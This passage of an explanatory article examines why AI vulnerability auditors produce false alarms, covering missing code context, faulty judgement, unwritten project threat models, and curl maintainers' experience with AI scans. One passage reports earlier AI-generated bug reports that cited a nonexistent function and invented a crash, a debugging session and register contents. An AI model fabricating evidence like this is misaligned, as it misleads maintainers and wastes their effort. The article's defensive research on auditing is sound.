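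In that test, the researchers gave RepoAudit the exact sources and sinks for every known flaw. It found 27 of the 64, which is much better than finding none, but it missed the other 37 even though it had been told which functions mattered. In 13 of the missed cases, the model failed to follow the branches and jumps, and 11 involved several threads running at once. In most of the rest, the path was longer than three layers of calls or the model overlooked a crucial statement along it.

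Comparing RepoAudit with CodeQL doesn't separate the effect of the information from the differences between the tools. For the revision, Li and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that gave detectors specifications of the project's own functions. Recall improved, and they concluded that incomplete knowledge of these functions is a key limit on detection. This supports the missing-context explanation, at least for missed flaws, because a tool that couldn't reason about the code would have gained little from the specifications.

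Specifications would not necessarily cut false alarms, and some kinds could add to them. Telling an auditor that `dev_alloc_skb` allocates memory, for example, gives it new places to look for leaks. IRIS queries its model about every function that a project imports or defines, and Li and colleagues credit this thoroughness for its comparatively good recall, such as 19 of 51 known file-path flaws in the January edition. The same procedure put `Map.put` on the list of dangerous operations. IRIS issued about 2,800 warnings on twelve Java projects, and 101 of the 107 that the researchers checked were false. Li, Dutta and Naik say that the model's second check of each path drastically reduces false alarms, which can be true even if many remain.

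To reduce false alarms, a specification has to say what is safe. For gpac, that might take one line per function, stating that the result is never null when callers follow the rules. Li and colleagues suggest that tools infer such facts from documentation and usage, then check them against the project's actual data flows and known sanitizers before relying on them. The check is essential because, if gpac's convention has an exception, a tool that accepted the line without checking it would drop 4,827 warnings, including the one that identified a real flaw. Controlled experiments would have to test whether giving auditors more of the surrounding code reduces false alarms as well as a specification does.

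## Whether more code in view removes the false alarms

The simplest way to test whether more code removes the false alarms is to show a model the same function twice, once alone and once with the code around it, and compare the answers. If the answers improve with the extra code, that would suggest the errors came from missing context.

### Adding callers and callees

Lira and colleagues ran this experiment in April 2026 on 509 known flaws in C, C++ and Python. They used four inexpensive models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini. Adding either callees or callers roughly doubled the length of the prompts.

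The comparison between two settings uses McNemar's test, which looks only at the functions whose answers changed between them. If the extra code made no real difference, about as many answers should improve as get worse. When GPT-4.1 Mini was also given callees, 52 answers got worse and five improved, according to a calculation from the published statistics. The share of flaws it caught fell from 74% to 54%. Adding callers lowered GPT-5 Mini's share from 88% to 77%.

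Those are two of the three statistically significant differences among twelve comparisons. Lira and colleagues write that all three favoured less context, but that description doesn't fit the third well. GPT-4.1 Mini did worse with callees than with callers, and the two kinds of prompt were about equally long.

A real flaw is still there when a model sees more of the program, so missing context can't explain the lost detections, which look like faulty judgement. The test couldn't measure false alarms because every function in it was vulnerable. A model that always answered "vulnerable" would have caught 100% of the flaws, so it is hard to assess the two steadier models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which caught over 95% in every setting.

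### Choosing the context first

In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, Li and colleagues used test sets in which half the functions are safe. The two older models that did worse with raw context had an unusually hard time, because the function and all its context had to fit into 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). That result says little about models that can read whole files. The system that Li and colleagues built instead, CPRVul, works in five steps:

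1. It downloads the project, builds a graph of the code, and extracts the function's callers, its callees and the global variables it uses.
2. GPT-4.1 writes a short security profile of each item. A caller's profile, for example, records where its data comes from and whether the caller has sanitized it.
3. GPT-4.1 scores each item's relevance to the function, and the system keeps the highest-scoring items that fit.
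4. For the training examples only, GPT-4.1 also sees the fix and the public description of the flaw, and explains why the function is vulnerable or safe.
5. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, trains on those explanations. In the test it sees only the function and the selected context.

One of the test sets was PrimeVul, a widely used collection of C and C++ functions. CPRVul classified 67.8% of those functions correctly, compared with 56.7% for the best older model, which was given each function alone. The false-positive rate matters more here. Calculated from the published accuracy and recall, it fell from 56% to 33%, while recall stayed at about 68% or 69%.

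Li and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Removing the profiles and the selection raised the false-positive rate on PrimeVul from 33% to 44%, but it also raised recall. Without the training on explanations, accuracy fell to 52.5%, barely better than a coin flip, even though the model still had the selected context. So choosing the context well reduced false alarms, but only in a model that had learned to reason about it. These results support both explanations, but they support the one about judgement more strongly.

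The largest gain was on flaws in permissions and access control, where the protections are most often in another function. Correct verdicts on these flaws rose from 25 to 38 out of 48. This is good evidence that missing context causes errors, though 48 functions is a small sample and Qwen2.5-Coder is a much larger model than the one it beat.

### A flaw and its fix

In a paired test, the model separately classifies a vulnerable function and its fixed version, in which the guard is visible. It gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. PrimeVul introduced this kind of test in 2024, and GPT-4 got 12.9% of the pairs right.

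More recent models have done only slightly better. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave seven models only the text of each function. On PrimeVul, the models got between 7% and 18% of pairs right. The table shows results for three of them on a larger set of 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Flagged only the vulnerable version | Flagged both | Cleared both | Flagged only the fixed version |
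|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |

GPT-5.2 caught 93% of the vulnerable functions and also flagged 84% of the fixed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 71% and 55%.

A model can get pairs right by luck. If it flags every function with probability *p*, regardless of the code, it will get *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right and exactly reverse the same share. A coin flip gets 25% of pairs right, about as many as Grok 4.3, but it also reverses 25%. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones. The coin scores zero, while Grok 4.3 scores 21.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 15.8 and GPT-5.2 scores 9.2. All three models therefore respond to fixes, but not very often. Of the 68 models in the study, most of them small open ones, 37 had scores statistically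 indistinguishable from zero.

Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads an open model's internal activations, to pick out the vulnerable version in each pair. When the two versions were nearly equal in length, the probe typically chose correctly 78% of the time. For the six models on which they compared methods directly, the models' own verdicts picked out the vulnerable version only 50% to 57% of the time. The activations therefore contain information that distinguishes the two versions, but the verdicts make little use of it, which favours faulty judgement as the explanation. That information may not be much like an understanding of guards, though, because the probe did little better than chance when a fix removed code instead of adding it.

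*TREAT* (2025) reports a very different result, with GPT-4.1 getting 90.8% of PrimeVul's pairs right. That would require classifying at least 90.8% of the individual functions correctly, yet Li and colleagues measured GPT-4.1 at 51.9% on PrimeVul functions. Li and colleagues left out long functions, but that can hardly explain the gap. The two tests probably posed or scored the task differently.

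### Asking about one particular flaw

Paired scores may understate models' ability. A fixed function can still contain another flaw, or something that would be dangerous if a caller misused it. A model that flags the function for either reason fails the pair even if it noticed the guard.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* avoids this problem by checking explanations. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 recently disclosed flaws and checked whether the model still reported the same flaw after the fix. With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, the model found 27 of the flaws and repeated none of those claims about the fixed code. In a mode that let it think for longer, it found 34 and repeated eight. With the paper's own prompt, which has the model list the developer's assumptions and work out when each would fail, it found 39 and repeated six.

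These results are far better than the paired scores, and they weaken the argument that the model's judgement is faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stops reporting a particular flaw when a fix within the function removes it.

The researchers also reviewed the first finding that their prompt produced for each vulnerable function. Of the 50 findings, 37 were real and 13 were false. In ten of the false ones, a caller or a guard that the function called prevented the problem. In the other three, the model had overlooked a constraint inside the function itself. (One of the flaws that the prompt missed was a matter of policy: a user without permission to download a file should not be able to share it, which is a rule of that application and not of security in general.)

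The ten-to-three result is the strongest evidence here that missing context causes false alarms. But the model saw only one function at a time, so most of its mistakes were bound to involve code it couldn't see. The result doesn't show that the model would have judged correctly if it had also seen the callers. In the project-wide scans by Li and colleagues, general agents could open any file and still overlooked guards.

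### Drawing attention to the guard

Perhaps models overlook guards because nothing draws attention to them. *Trusting the Tool* tests this by keeping the code the same and varying the notes that accompany it. An analysis program generates these notes, which list each risky operation in a function and the checks that guard it, and the model reads them before giving its verdict.

Giving the models complete, accurate notes on the code raised accuracy by only two percentage points, which is within the range of chance. If the models had simply failed to see the checks, the notes should have helped much more. In a preliminary experiment on short Python programs, all 337 claims that a DeepSeek model made about the code's structure, such as which branch leads where, were correct. The researchers concluded that the models read code accurately but misjudge its importance.

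For some fixed functions, the researchers wrote notes falsely claiming that the check added by the fix was missing. These notes unexpectedly reduced false alarms. The DeepSeek model correctly cleared 79% of these functions with false notes, compared with 67% with true ones. The false claim led the model to look for the check, which it found. A second DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before answering, improved from 37% with true notes to 55% with false ones.

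When the notes on a vulnerable function instead claimed that the missing check existed, the first model's detection rate fell from 75% to 64%. On average, false assurances also changed the verdicts of seven other models more than false warnings did.

So a model can recognise a guard in the code it is given, but often doesn't look for one until it has a specific claim to dispute. This is a fairly shallow failure of judgement, and it may be easy to fix. An auditor could name the exact check it believes is missing, then search for it in a separate step. The researchers tried something similar against false assurances. Checking each note in a separate request, then showing the model which notes had failed, raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

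Each of these functions was self-contained, so the guard was never more than a few lines away. In a whole project, an auditor also has to work out where to look for it.

### Irrelevant code as a distraction

Raw context may fail partly because most of it is unrelated to the suspected flaw. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing Precise and Complete Code Context to Guide LLM*, used this idea to build a tool that filters warnings from conventional analysers. For each warning, the tool finds the files the warning depends on and keeps only the lines that affect it.

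One example is a program that copies 100 characters into one of two buffers, which hold 50 and 100 characters. A constant defined in a different file always selects the larger buffer, but an analyser that ignores the constant reports an overflow. A language model can't correct this mistake if it is given only the function, and if it is given every related file in full, it has to find the one line that matters among thousands. In tests on real projects, an open language model given only the relevant lines removed over 85% of the false warnings.

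But relevant context doesn't make every model reliable. In *ZeroFalse*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the path that CodeQL had traced from source to sink, including any steps that might sanitize the value. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. On warnings from seven real projects, GPT-5 scored 0.955 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.372. Both had the same kind of evidence, so the difference must come from how they judged it.

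Irrelevant material also seems to distract a model only when there is a lot of it. In *Trusting the Tool*, correct notes about operations unrelated to the fix did not change accuracy. In the test by Lira and colleagues, thousands of extra tokens of callees did make GPT-4.1 Mini perform worse. Distraction may therefore matter mainly for weaker models and long prompts, and if so it should fade as models improve.

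### Guards that the function never mentions

An agent can easily look up a function whose name appears in the code it is reading. The invoice handler in the first section contains the names `database.find` and `Invoice`, but nothing in it indicates that a row policy exists. To find the policy, an agent would have to suspect that one exists and search for it without knowing its name.

This may be the most important reason auditors miss cross-cutting invariants, but no published experiment seems to isolate it. One could build two versions of the invoice application, one in which the handler calls an ownership check by name and one in which the database enforces the same rule without the handler mentioning it. If the same agent raised many more false alarms on the second version, the unmentioned guard would be the cause.

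The closest evidence comes from repairing flaws. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) asked models to fix missing or faulty permission checks, which usually requires finding out how the rest of the project checks permissions. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 30.4% of cases when it could use only the file in question, and in 75.4% when it had tools for navigating the project and help applying its changes. Claude Code, a complete agent running on the same model, reached 79.0%.

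This supports missing context as a cause of the false alarms, but some of the gain came from the help with applying changes. The task also gave the model a reason to search, because the missing check had already been identified and the model had to write one that fitted the project. An auditor that has judged a handler to be unprotected may stop reading.

*Antaeus* tries to make that search unnecessary. Before examining any function, an agent reads the whole project and describes its purpose, its users, the resources it handles and the interfaces it exposes, with file paths and short excerpts as evidence. Every later prompt about a single function includes this description. In the invoice example, the description would prevent the false alarm only if the agent had noticed the row policy and included it.

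### Prompts that suggest a flaw

The wording of the prompt can also produce false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues tested this with eight models on PrimeVul's pairs. In one experiment, the prompt said that an earlier automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable. When the prompt said "vulnerable", Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions and 32 points more of the safe ones. GPT-5.2 flagged 9 points fewer of the vulnerable functions and 11 points fewer of the safe ones.

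Another experiment compared a prompt warning that a missed flaw could lead to a security breach with one noting that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays. All eight models flagged more code with the breach warning. For GPT-5.2, the difference was about 21 points on vulnerable functions and 22 on safe ones.

Most of this difference came from the reassuring prompt, which lowered recall by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral request. The warning left recall almost unchanged, perhaps because a plain request to look for vulnerabilities already makes models about as likely to flag them as a warning does.

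Precision hardly moved in either experiment, as the faulty-judgement explanation predicts.

This seems to contradict *Trusting the Tool*, in which false alarms made verdicts more accurate. The results probably differ because a model can check a specific claim, such as that line 40 lacks a bounds check, while a bare label of "vulnerable" gives it nothing specific to check. The two studies mostly used different models, so this explanation is tentative.

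### Semgrep's test of two agents

In September 2025, Semgrep had two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4) and OpenAI's Codex (running o4-mini), search 11 large open-source web applications written in Python for security flaws. The prompt took the flaws for granted, telling the agents that someone had already reported several of a given type and asking them to find and fix them all. Semgrep reviewed all 445 findings by hand and confirmed 46 of Claude Code's 330 and 21 of Codex's 115.

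How many of the false alarms came from the wording is unknown, because Semgrep didn't try a neutral version. The findings themselves suggest several causes:

- Only two of Claude Code's 38 reports of SQL injection were real. The model often proposed making a query safe that was safe already, which looks like faulty judgement.
- Claude Code also had trouble following data from the server to the browser, and sometimes failed to recognise sanitization on the server. Either missing context or faulty judgement could explain this.
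- Its IDOR findings depended heavily on the application. All ten were real in one application, and none of seven were in another. A central guard in the second application would produce this pattern, although Semgrep doesn't say whether there was one.

Many of the IDOR findings also looked correct to Semgrep's own reviewers until they tested them on the running application. If experts can't tell from the code alone, bad judgement probably doesn't explain all of the agents' mistakes.

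The results also changed from run to run. Semgrep repeated the IDOR search three times on three of the applications, and one of them yielded 3, then 6, then 11 findings that only partly overlapped. All ten of Claude Code's findings in that application had been real, so the run with 3 findings probably missed real flaws. A single scan is a poor measure of an agent, and a flaw may still be present even if the next scan doesn't report it.

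Semgrep suspects that the variation comes from how agents manage their memory. When an agent has read more than it can hold, it summarises, and the summary may leave out the name of a function or a guard. In one application, an agent proposed an incomplete fix because it didn't reuse an existing class that handled authorization. If Semgrep is right, an agent can open the file that contains the guard and still lack that context when it writes its report. Missing context would then be harder to distinguish from faulty judgement than the experiments on single functions suggest.

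Agents have become much less prone to false alarms since the 2025 test, judging by Codex's few warnings in the project-wide scans and the precision of Anthropic's Mythos in Semgrep's 2026 comparison. But those two tests differed from the 2025 one in their code, types of flaw and instructions. Running current agents on the same 11 applications, with both the old prompt and a version that doesn't assume any flaws exist, would show how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from better prompts.

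## Bugs, vulnerabilities and the rules a project sets

According to the missing-policy explanation, code alone doesn't determine whether a bug counts as a vulnerability. Two bugs in curl, the data-transfer tool, illustrate this. Both involve a stray dot in a website's name.

One bug involved cookies, the small pieces of data that a site asks a client to store and send back. A site must not set a cookie for a whole public suffix such as `co.uk`, because the cookie would work across unrelated sites. curl blocked this for `co.uk` but not for `co.uk.`, with a trailing dot. The other bug involved the certificates that prove a site's identity. A certificate for `*.example.com` should not cover `.example.com`, with a leading dot, but some builds of curl accepted the match. Stenberg recounts that curl's maintainers called the cookie bug a vulnerability and the certificate bug an ordinary bug.

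Both bugs are small mistakes in comparing names, and the difference between them lies outside curl's code. The internet's naming system accepts a dot at the end of a name, so curl can reach such a site normally. The naming system rejects a dot at the start, so to exploit the certificate bug, an attacker generally must already be able to change settings on the victim's computer. The person who reported the certificate bug appealed to MITRE, which settles disputes in the CVE programme, the system that assigns identifiers to publicly known vulnerabilities. MITRE sided with curl in June 2026, more than four months later.

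Even an AI auditor that knows how website names work can't learn from the code how unlikely an attack must be before the project stops calling the bug a vulnerability.

### What curl's maintainers decided

In May 2026, curl's maintainers received a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, writes that the security team spent some hours on the five and accepted one as a vulnerability, at low severity. Another was an ordinary bug. The other three described shortcomings already covered in curl's API documentation, the manual for programmers who build curl into their own software.

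Those three seem to result more from missing context than from a missing policy, because the rule existed in writing. The scan covered 178,000 lines in curl's two source directories. Curl keeps its documentation elsewhere, so Mythos may never have opened the relevant pages.

In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits finished a week-long review of curl with OpenAI, presumably using its models. According to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the review produced 22 issues of varying severity. The maintainers confirmed one as a vulnerability. The rest were ordinary bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives.

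The largest batch came from OSS Scanner, a free, opt-in service for open-source projects that Anthropic launched in October 2026. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company's models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, but people had been able to review only about 6,000. OSS Scanner sends its findings straight to the maintainers without human review. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, adds that AI agents check the findings first, and that each report includes a reproducer, a script or input that triggers the problem. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

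curl's first bundle arrived on 5 November with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. It also listed 23 findings that the scanner itself had classed as ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts on the 45: five vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 ordinary bugs, three that were not bugs at all and one that was completely wrong.

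| Batch | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Real problems of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos on curl, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Trail of Bits and OpenAI on curl, June 2026 | 22 | 1 | All but "a few" |
| OSS Scanner on curl, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 41 |
| OSS Scanner on wolfSSL, by October 2026 | 74 | 5 (given CVEs) | 72 (called "valid") |

The last row comes from a maintainer of wolfSSL, an encryption library, whom Cornelißen quotes from Anthropic's announcement. The wolfSSL and curl results are similar, although the first sounds like a success and the second like a failure. On curl, about 91% of OSS Scanner's findings were real problems and 11% were vulnerabilities. For wolfSSL the figures are 97% and 7%. *About this dashboard* defines Anthropic's "true positive rate" to include duplicates and findings that maintainers have decided not to fix. A vendor and a maintainer can therefore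 publish very different precision figures for the same batch of findings without either making a mistake.

The disagreement over the 45 is also milder than it looks from the 11% figure. The scanner rated the 36 ordinary bugs as low-severity vulnerabilities, and curl's maintainers put them one step lower. Stenberg says curl has been gradually raising its requirements for "low" and now treats more of the far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs.

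Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received turned out to be ordinary bugs. In this batch the share was 80%. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The higher bar for calling a bug a vulnerability explains some of it, but nobody has published how much. The change in that bar is good evidence that the code alone doesn't determine which bugs count as vulnerabilities. A bug that curl would have called a vulnerability in the spring could be an ordinary bug by November, even if the code hadn't changed.

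OSS Scanner does much better on serious flaws. Testers working for Anthropic checked 97 of its high and critical findings, from 48 projects. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that 85 met the company's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. Cornelißen objects that the test left out medium and low findings, which account for much of the tedious work of triage. curl's batch provides results for those findings, though only for one project.

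The same scanner had also found one of curl's worst flaws in years. In September it reported a use-after-free, a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could use it to run its own code on the victim's computer. The security team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it high. Such a flaw is clearly a security matter whatever a project's rules say. Those rules probably matter most near the bottom of the severity scale, where OSS Scanner's 45 findings were.

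### Four outcomes under one name

People use "false positive" for at least four different outcomes, and each has a different remedy.

| Outcome | What is wrong with the finding | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The code or the crash doesn't exist | A report about a function that the program doesn't contain | Checking the quoted code and running the reproducer |
| Prevented by a guard | Something elsewhere stops the attack | The invoice leak that a row policy blocks | Finding the guard, or trying the attack on the full system |
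| Real, but outside the threat model | The attack needs somebody whom the project already trusts | A crash that needs a hostile configuration file | A written threat model |
| Real, but not a security matter | The bug occurs, but an attacker gains nothing worth having | A small memory leak after a failed connection | A rule about how much harm counts |

The curl project's main complaint about AI used to be fabrication. In his October slides, Stenberg analyzes a report that named a function curl doesn't have, supported by an invented crash, debugging session and set of register contents. He now says such reports have been "practically gone" since spring 2026. The reports that replaced them are mostly accurate, and there are far more of them.

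Missed guards don't seem to be the main problem for curl either. Only four of OSS Scanner's 45 findings described no real problem. The completely wrong one was perhaps the closest to a missed guard, because curl's existing code already prevented the vulnerability that the report warned about, and the proposed patch would have introduced it. Some of the 36 ordinary bugs may be harmless only because other code limits their effects. If so, guards matter more than they appear to from the count.

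Mythos identified many of the guards that apply across curl's code. According to its report, size limits on buffers, maximum values in number parsing and caps on server responses prevent whole classes of bugs. Those guards appear throughout the source code, so they are easier to notice than a row policy in a database. An audit of a web application with hidden permission checks could produce a very different mix of false alarms.

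*not a security issue* gives examples of the other two outcomes. Its author ran AI-assisted scanners on curl in May 2026. One scanner found that curl's command-line tool handles the parts of a web form recursively, with no limit on depth, and built a 150,000-line configuration file that crashed the program. The crash is real, but it requires the user to run curl with an attacker's file or arguments, and an attacker who can arrange that could have the user run a far more destructive command instead. Another finding, a small memory leak after an error in a directory lookup, is worth fixing but isn't a security issue.

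These two outcomes need separate names because a threat model can change with the deployment. If a company built a website that ran curl on configuration files uploaded by strangers, the crash would matter, although the company would probably be to blame. The leak would still be small. Some cases, such as the certificate bug, fit both descriptions. MITRE rejected that bug because it required a privileged local attacker, which the threat model excludes, while Stenberg mainly stressed how improbable the whole sequence was.

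Improbable sequences are now common. Stenberg complains that AI models combine curl options in ways that no real application is likely to use, or whose odd effects would appear every time, so a developer would spot them at once. Reporting these is partly a fault of judgement, since an auditor might learn to filter them out without any policy, using general knowledge of what programmers plausibly do.

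### Reporters before AI

People made the same mistakes before they had AI. In 2018 someone used HackerOne, a platform through which organisations pay outsiders for finding flaws, to report that a server accepted a particular kind of web request. The report had a critical rating, but reviewers closed it as spam because it reused a published demonstration. Stenberg, whose project has handled well over a thousand vulnerability reports, says people commonly report behaviour that the documentation describes or explicitly warns about. He also says that AI models are bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities, but that human reporters are too.

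That fits the missing-policy explanation, since human outsiders and models lack the same information about the project. It doesn't show whether AI has made the problem worse. Recent reports to curl can't provide a comparison, because all of the hundreds it received in the months before late October 2026 involved AI to some extent. In earlier years curl received both AI-assisted reports and others, but none of the published figures separate the two.

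curl's bounty programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities between April 2019 and January 2026. The project confirmed 81 between the start of 2026 and 17 November that year. The comparison is rough, because the totals cover slightly different kinds of report and include only confirmed vulnerabilities, but it shows that the surge in ordinary bugs came with many more real flaws.

### Why reviewers reject bounty reports

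In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 public reports from 316 HackerOne programmes, including 180 about curl. Reviewers had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400 (14%). That rejection rate doesn't measure how often reporters are wrong, because many reports never become public.

For one type of flaw, the disclosure of information, Zheng and colleagues sorted the reasons for rejection into 15 categories. They fall roughly into these groups:

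- Nothing was wrong. The reviewer couldn't reproduce the problem, or the exposed file was public or had working access controls.
- The problem was out of bounds. It lay in somebody else's service, in a part of the system that the programme excluded, or behind a condition such as physical access.
- The information was harmless, such as a version number, a file path or a test password.
- The behaviour was intended, or was normal for the protocol.
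- The report was a duplicate, spam or irrelevant.

"Invalid" therefore groups together the same outcomes as "false positive". One rejected report correctly identified a website that revealed the location of its files, but the programme didn't cover that website.

The researchers then asked GPT-5 to classify each report as valid or invalid. It got 82% of the test set right, but accepting every report would have scored 86%. It accepted 91% of the valid reports and about 72% of the invalid ones. GPT-5 had only the text of each report, so this tested whether a convincing write-up was enough for it to accept a report, and usually it was.

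Zheng and colleagues tried adding two kinds of reviewer knowledge on the information-disclosure reports. The first was the programme's official scope, mostly a list of web addresses and other assets. With it, GPT-5 rejected 33% of the invalid reports instead of 29%, but its mistaken rejections of valid reports rose from 13% to 23%. The second was a set of similar past reports, with the reason for each rejection. With these, GPT-5 rejected 86% of the invalid reports and wrongly rejected slightly fewer valid ones.

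So the system gained a great deal from knowing why a programme's reviewers had rejected similar claims, and little from knowing which websites the programme covers. Some of that gain may come from recognising near-copies. In the paper's example, the system retrieved a past report that the new report had cited. Copies are common in real triage, so the method could still save work, but it may help less with new kinds of flaws.

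Reviewers aren't fully consistent. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. The researchers suspect that reviewers are more lenient towards people they trust, although experienced reporters may also choose better targets or supply better evidence.

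One of their examples has a simpler explanation. Two people reported clickjacking, an attack in which a hostile page invisibly loads another site and tricks visitors into clicking on it. A software company fixed the problem in its application after somebody with a high reputation reported it. Kubernetes, an open-source project, dismissed the same problem on its website after somebody with a low reputation reported it. But the Kubernetes reviewer's stated reason was that a click there couldn't change anything sensitive. If that was true, the defect was a vulnerability on only one of the sites, and both reviewers were right.

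### Writing the threat model down

If auditors lack a project's rules, the project can write them down where auditors will look. curl's disclosure policy has a section called "Not security issues", which lists sixteen kinds of bug that don't count as vulnerabilities and explains why. A transfer that never ends, for example, isn't one, because applications already need a way to deal with stalled connections. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, lists what it trusts (the operating system and the developer's own code) and what it does not (data arriving from the network).

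According to *not a security issue* (2026), the scanners that examined curl in May read its policy without being told to. They found the form-handling crash and the small leak, checked both against the policy's list of exclusions and filed them as ordinary bugs. The article recommends giving a reason with every exclusion, so that readers can apply the rule to cases the list doesn't mention. The HackerOne results support this advice, since explained examples helped GPT-5 and a bare list of assets didn't.

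But the article gives no counts to support its claim that there was less noise than in comparable scans of projects without a policy. Despite the written policy, OSS Scanner listed 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities six months later. One likely reason is that curl's maintainers were raising their standard at the time, and an auditor can't apply a standard that the maintainers are still working out. Projects that enrol in OSS Scanner can supply their own guidance on which inputs are hostile and how to rate severity, so curl's later batches may show whether that helps.

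Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) identifies misunderstood trust boundaries as the most common cause of false positives. One team Anthropic worked with had a 40% false-positive rate on a large project. The findings were reproducible and the attacks worked, but the developers had dismissed them because they didn't fit the project's threat model. Another team reported that 90% of findings were exploitable when the threat model was well defined.

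These two figures come from different teams and different code, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of a threat model. Well-documented projects may also be easier to audit for other reasons.

Anthropic's guide recommends building a threat model in two steps. The AI model first writes a draft from the code, the documents and the project's past vulnerabilities. It then interviews somebody who knows the system about what they are building, what can go wrong and what they are doing about it. Anthropic calls the interview optional, but it can supply policies that nobody wrote down, which a draft based on the code and documents can't contain. The finished file goes into the project's repository, where auditors can later use it to decide what to search and to judge what they find.

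The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, ran the largest trial so far, scanning 230 repositories with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in August 2026. Before the scans, 75 project committees wrote threat models covering more than 180 repositories, recording what each project trusts, what it leaves to the people who run the software and what is out of scope. The foundation's security team checked every threat model against the code. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because the model did less work rediscovering known design decisions.

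That result measures an effect on cost. The foundation says only that false alarms were low and that the threat models limited findings outside their terms. It also plans extra reviews to catch findings that a threat model already covers, which suggests that some still reached the maintainers.

A threat model can also hide real flaws. Anthropic warns that an AI model may mistake an internet-facing service for an internal one and then report too little. An outdated threat model could cause that error across a whole project. In the invoice example, an auditor told that the database separates all customers would clear all 300 handlers, including any that had begun to connect as the table's owner.

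### When the missing rule is the flaw

People who build on software can't respect an assumption that nobody wrote down, which is a good reply to maintainers who dismiss reports as outside their threat model. If a library function is safe only with trusted input and its manual doesn't mention this, some programmer will eventually pass it untrusted data. The maintainers can call that misuse, but the resulting application is still vulnerable, and one sentence in the manual might have prevented it.

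Maintainers partly accept this. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* says that several recent reports to curl turned out to be about unclear documentation, and the Trail of Bits review also led to clarifications. *not a security issue* relays a similar observation from Piotr Karwasz, who works on the logging library Log4j. Most borderline reports there describe real behaviour that the threat model excludes, and the usual fix is a line of documentation saying whether the caller must trust an argument. Finding such a gap is useful, even if the auditor wrongly calls it a vulnerability.

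Some bugs are rightly called vulnerabilities. The article contrasts two functions that don't do what the manual says. One throws an error where the manual promises an empty result, which is an ordinary bug. The manual says the other makes text safe for a web page, but it doesn't. This is a vulnerability because programmers rely on that promise for their security.

The reply can go too far, though. Stenberg points out that curl's options, protocols and functions combine in an almost infinite number of ways, and no manual could describe them all. If every undocumented surprise were a vulnerability, AI models could go on finding them indefinitely. A more workable standard would be whether a reasonable programmer might depend on the behaviour for security. Applying it still takes judgement, and an auditor and a maintainer can disagree.

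Maintainers aren't neutral judges either, because each vulnerability they accept makes work for them. Stenberg argues that it also makes work for everybody else, since curl runs in around thirty billion installations and each new CVE prompts checks and updates. This work is a fair reason not to publish trivial cases, but it is also a motive to dismiss real ones. Since late October 2026, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can challenge a verdict, and its maintainers promise to reassess if the argument is convincing.

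## Checking a finding by running the code

The claim that false alarms are temporary depends mostly on running the code, because a working guard stops an attack even if the auditor never noticed the guard. Maintainers notice the difference this makes. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption library, calling the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling". Arapov says a report that now comes with a real exploit is "basically job done for an engineer".

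Current systems differ in detail, but many roughly follow the reference pipeline that Anthropic publishes for developers:

1. A model reads part of the code and proposes a flaw.
2. A model traces whether an attacker's input can reach the suspect operation, and looks for guards on the way.
3. An agent builds a test meant to trigger the flaw and runs it on an isolated copy of the software.
4. A second model or a person reviews the claim and the evidence for it.
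5. Whatever survives goes to the maintainers.

*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) uses a coding agent for tracing and testing. When the agent can't run a test, the report lists the conditions that remain unsettled and keeps its conclusion cautious.

Some systems judge a finding without running the code. Galea Curmi and Wilde forbid their reviewing model to run it and ask for a verdict from the source alone. They warn the model in the prompt not to confirm a finding if a primary control still blocks the attack, but the model has to recognise that control by reading the code.

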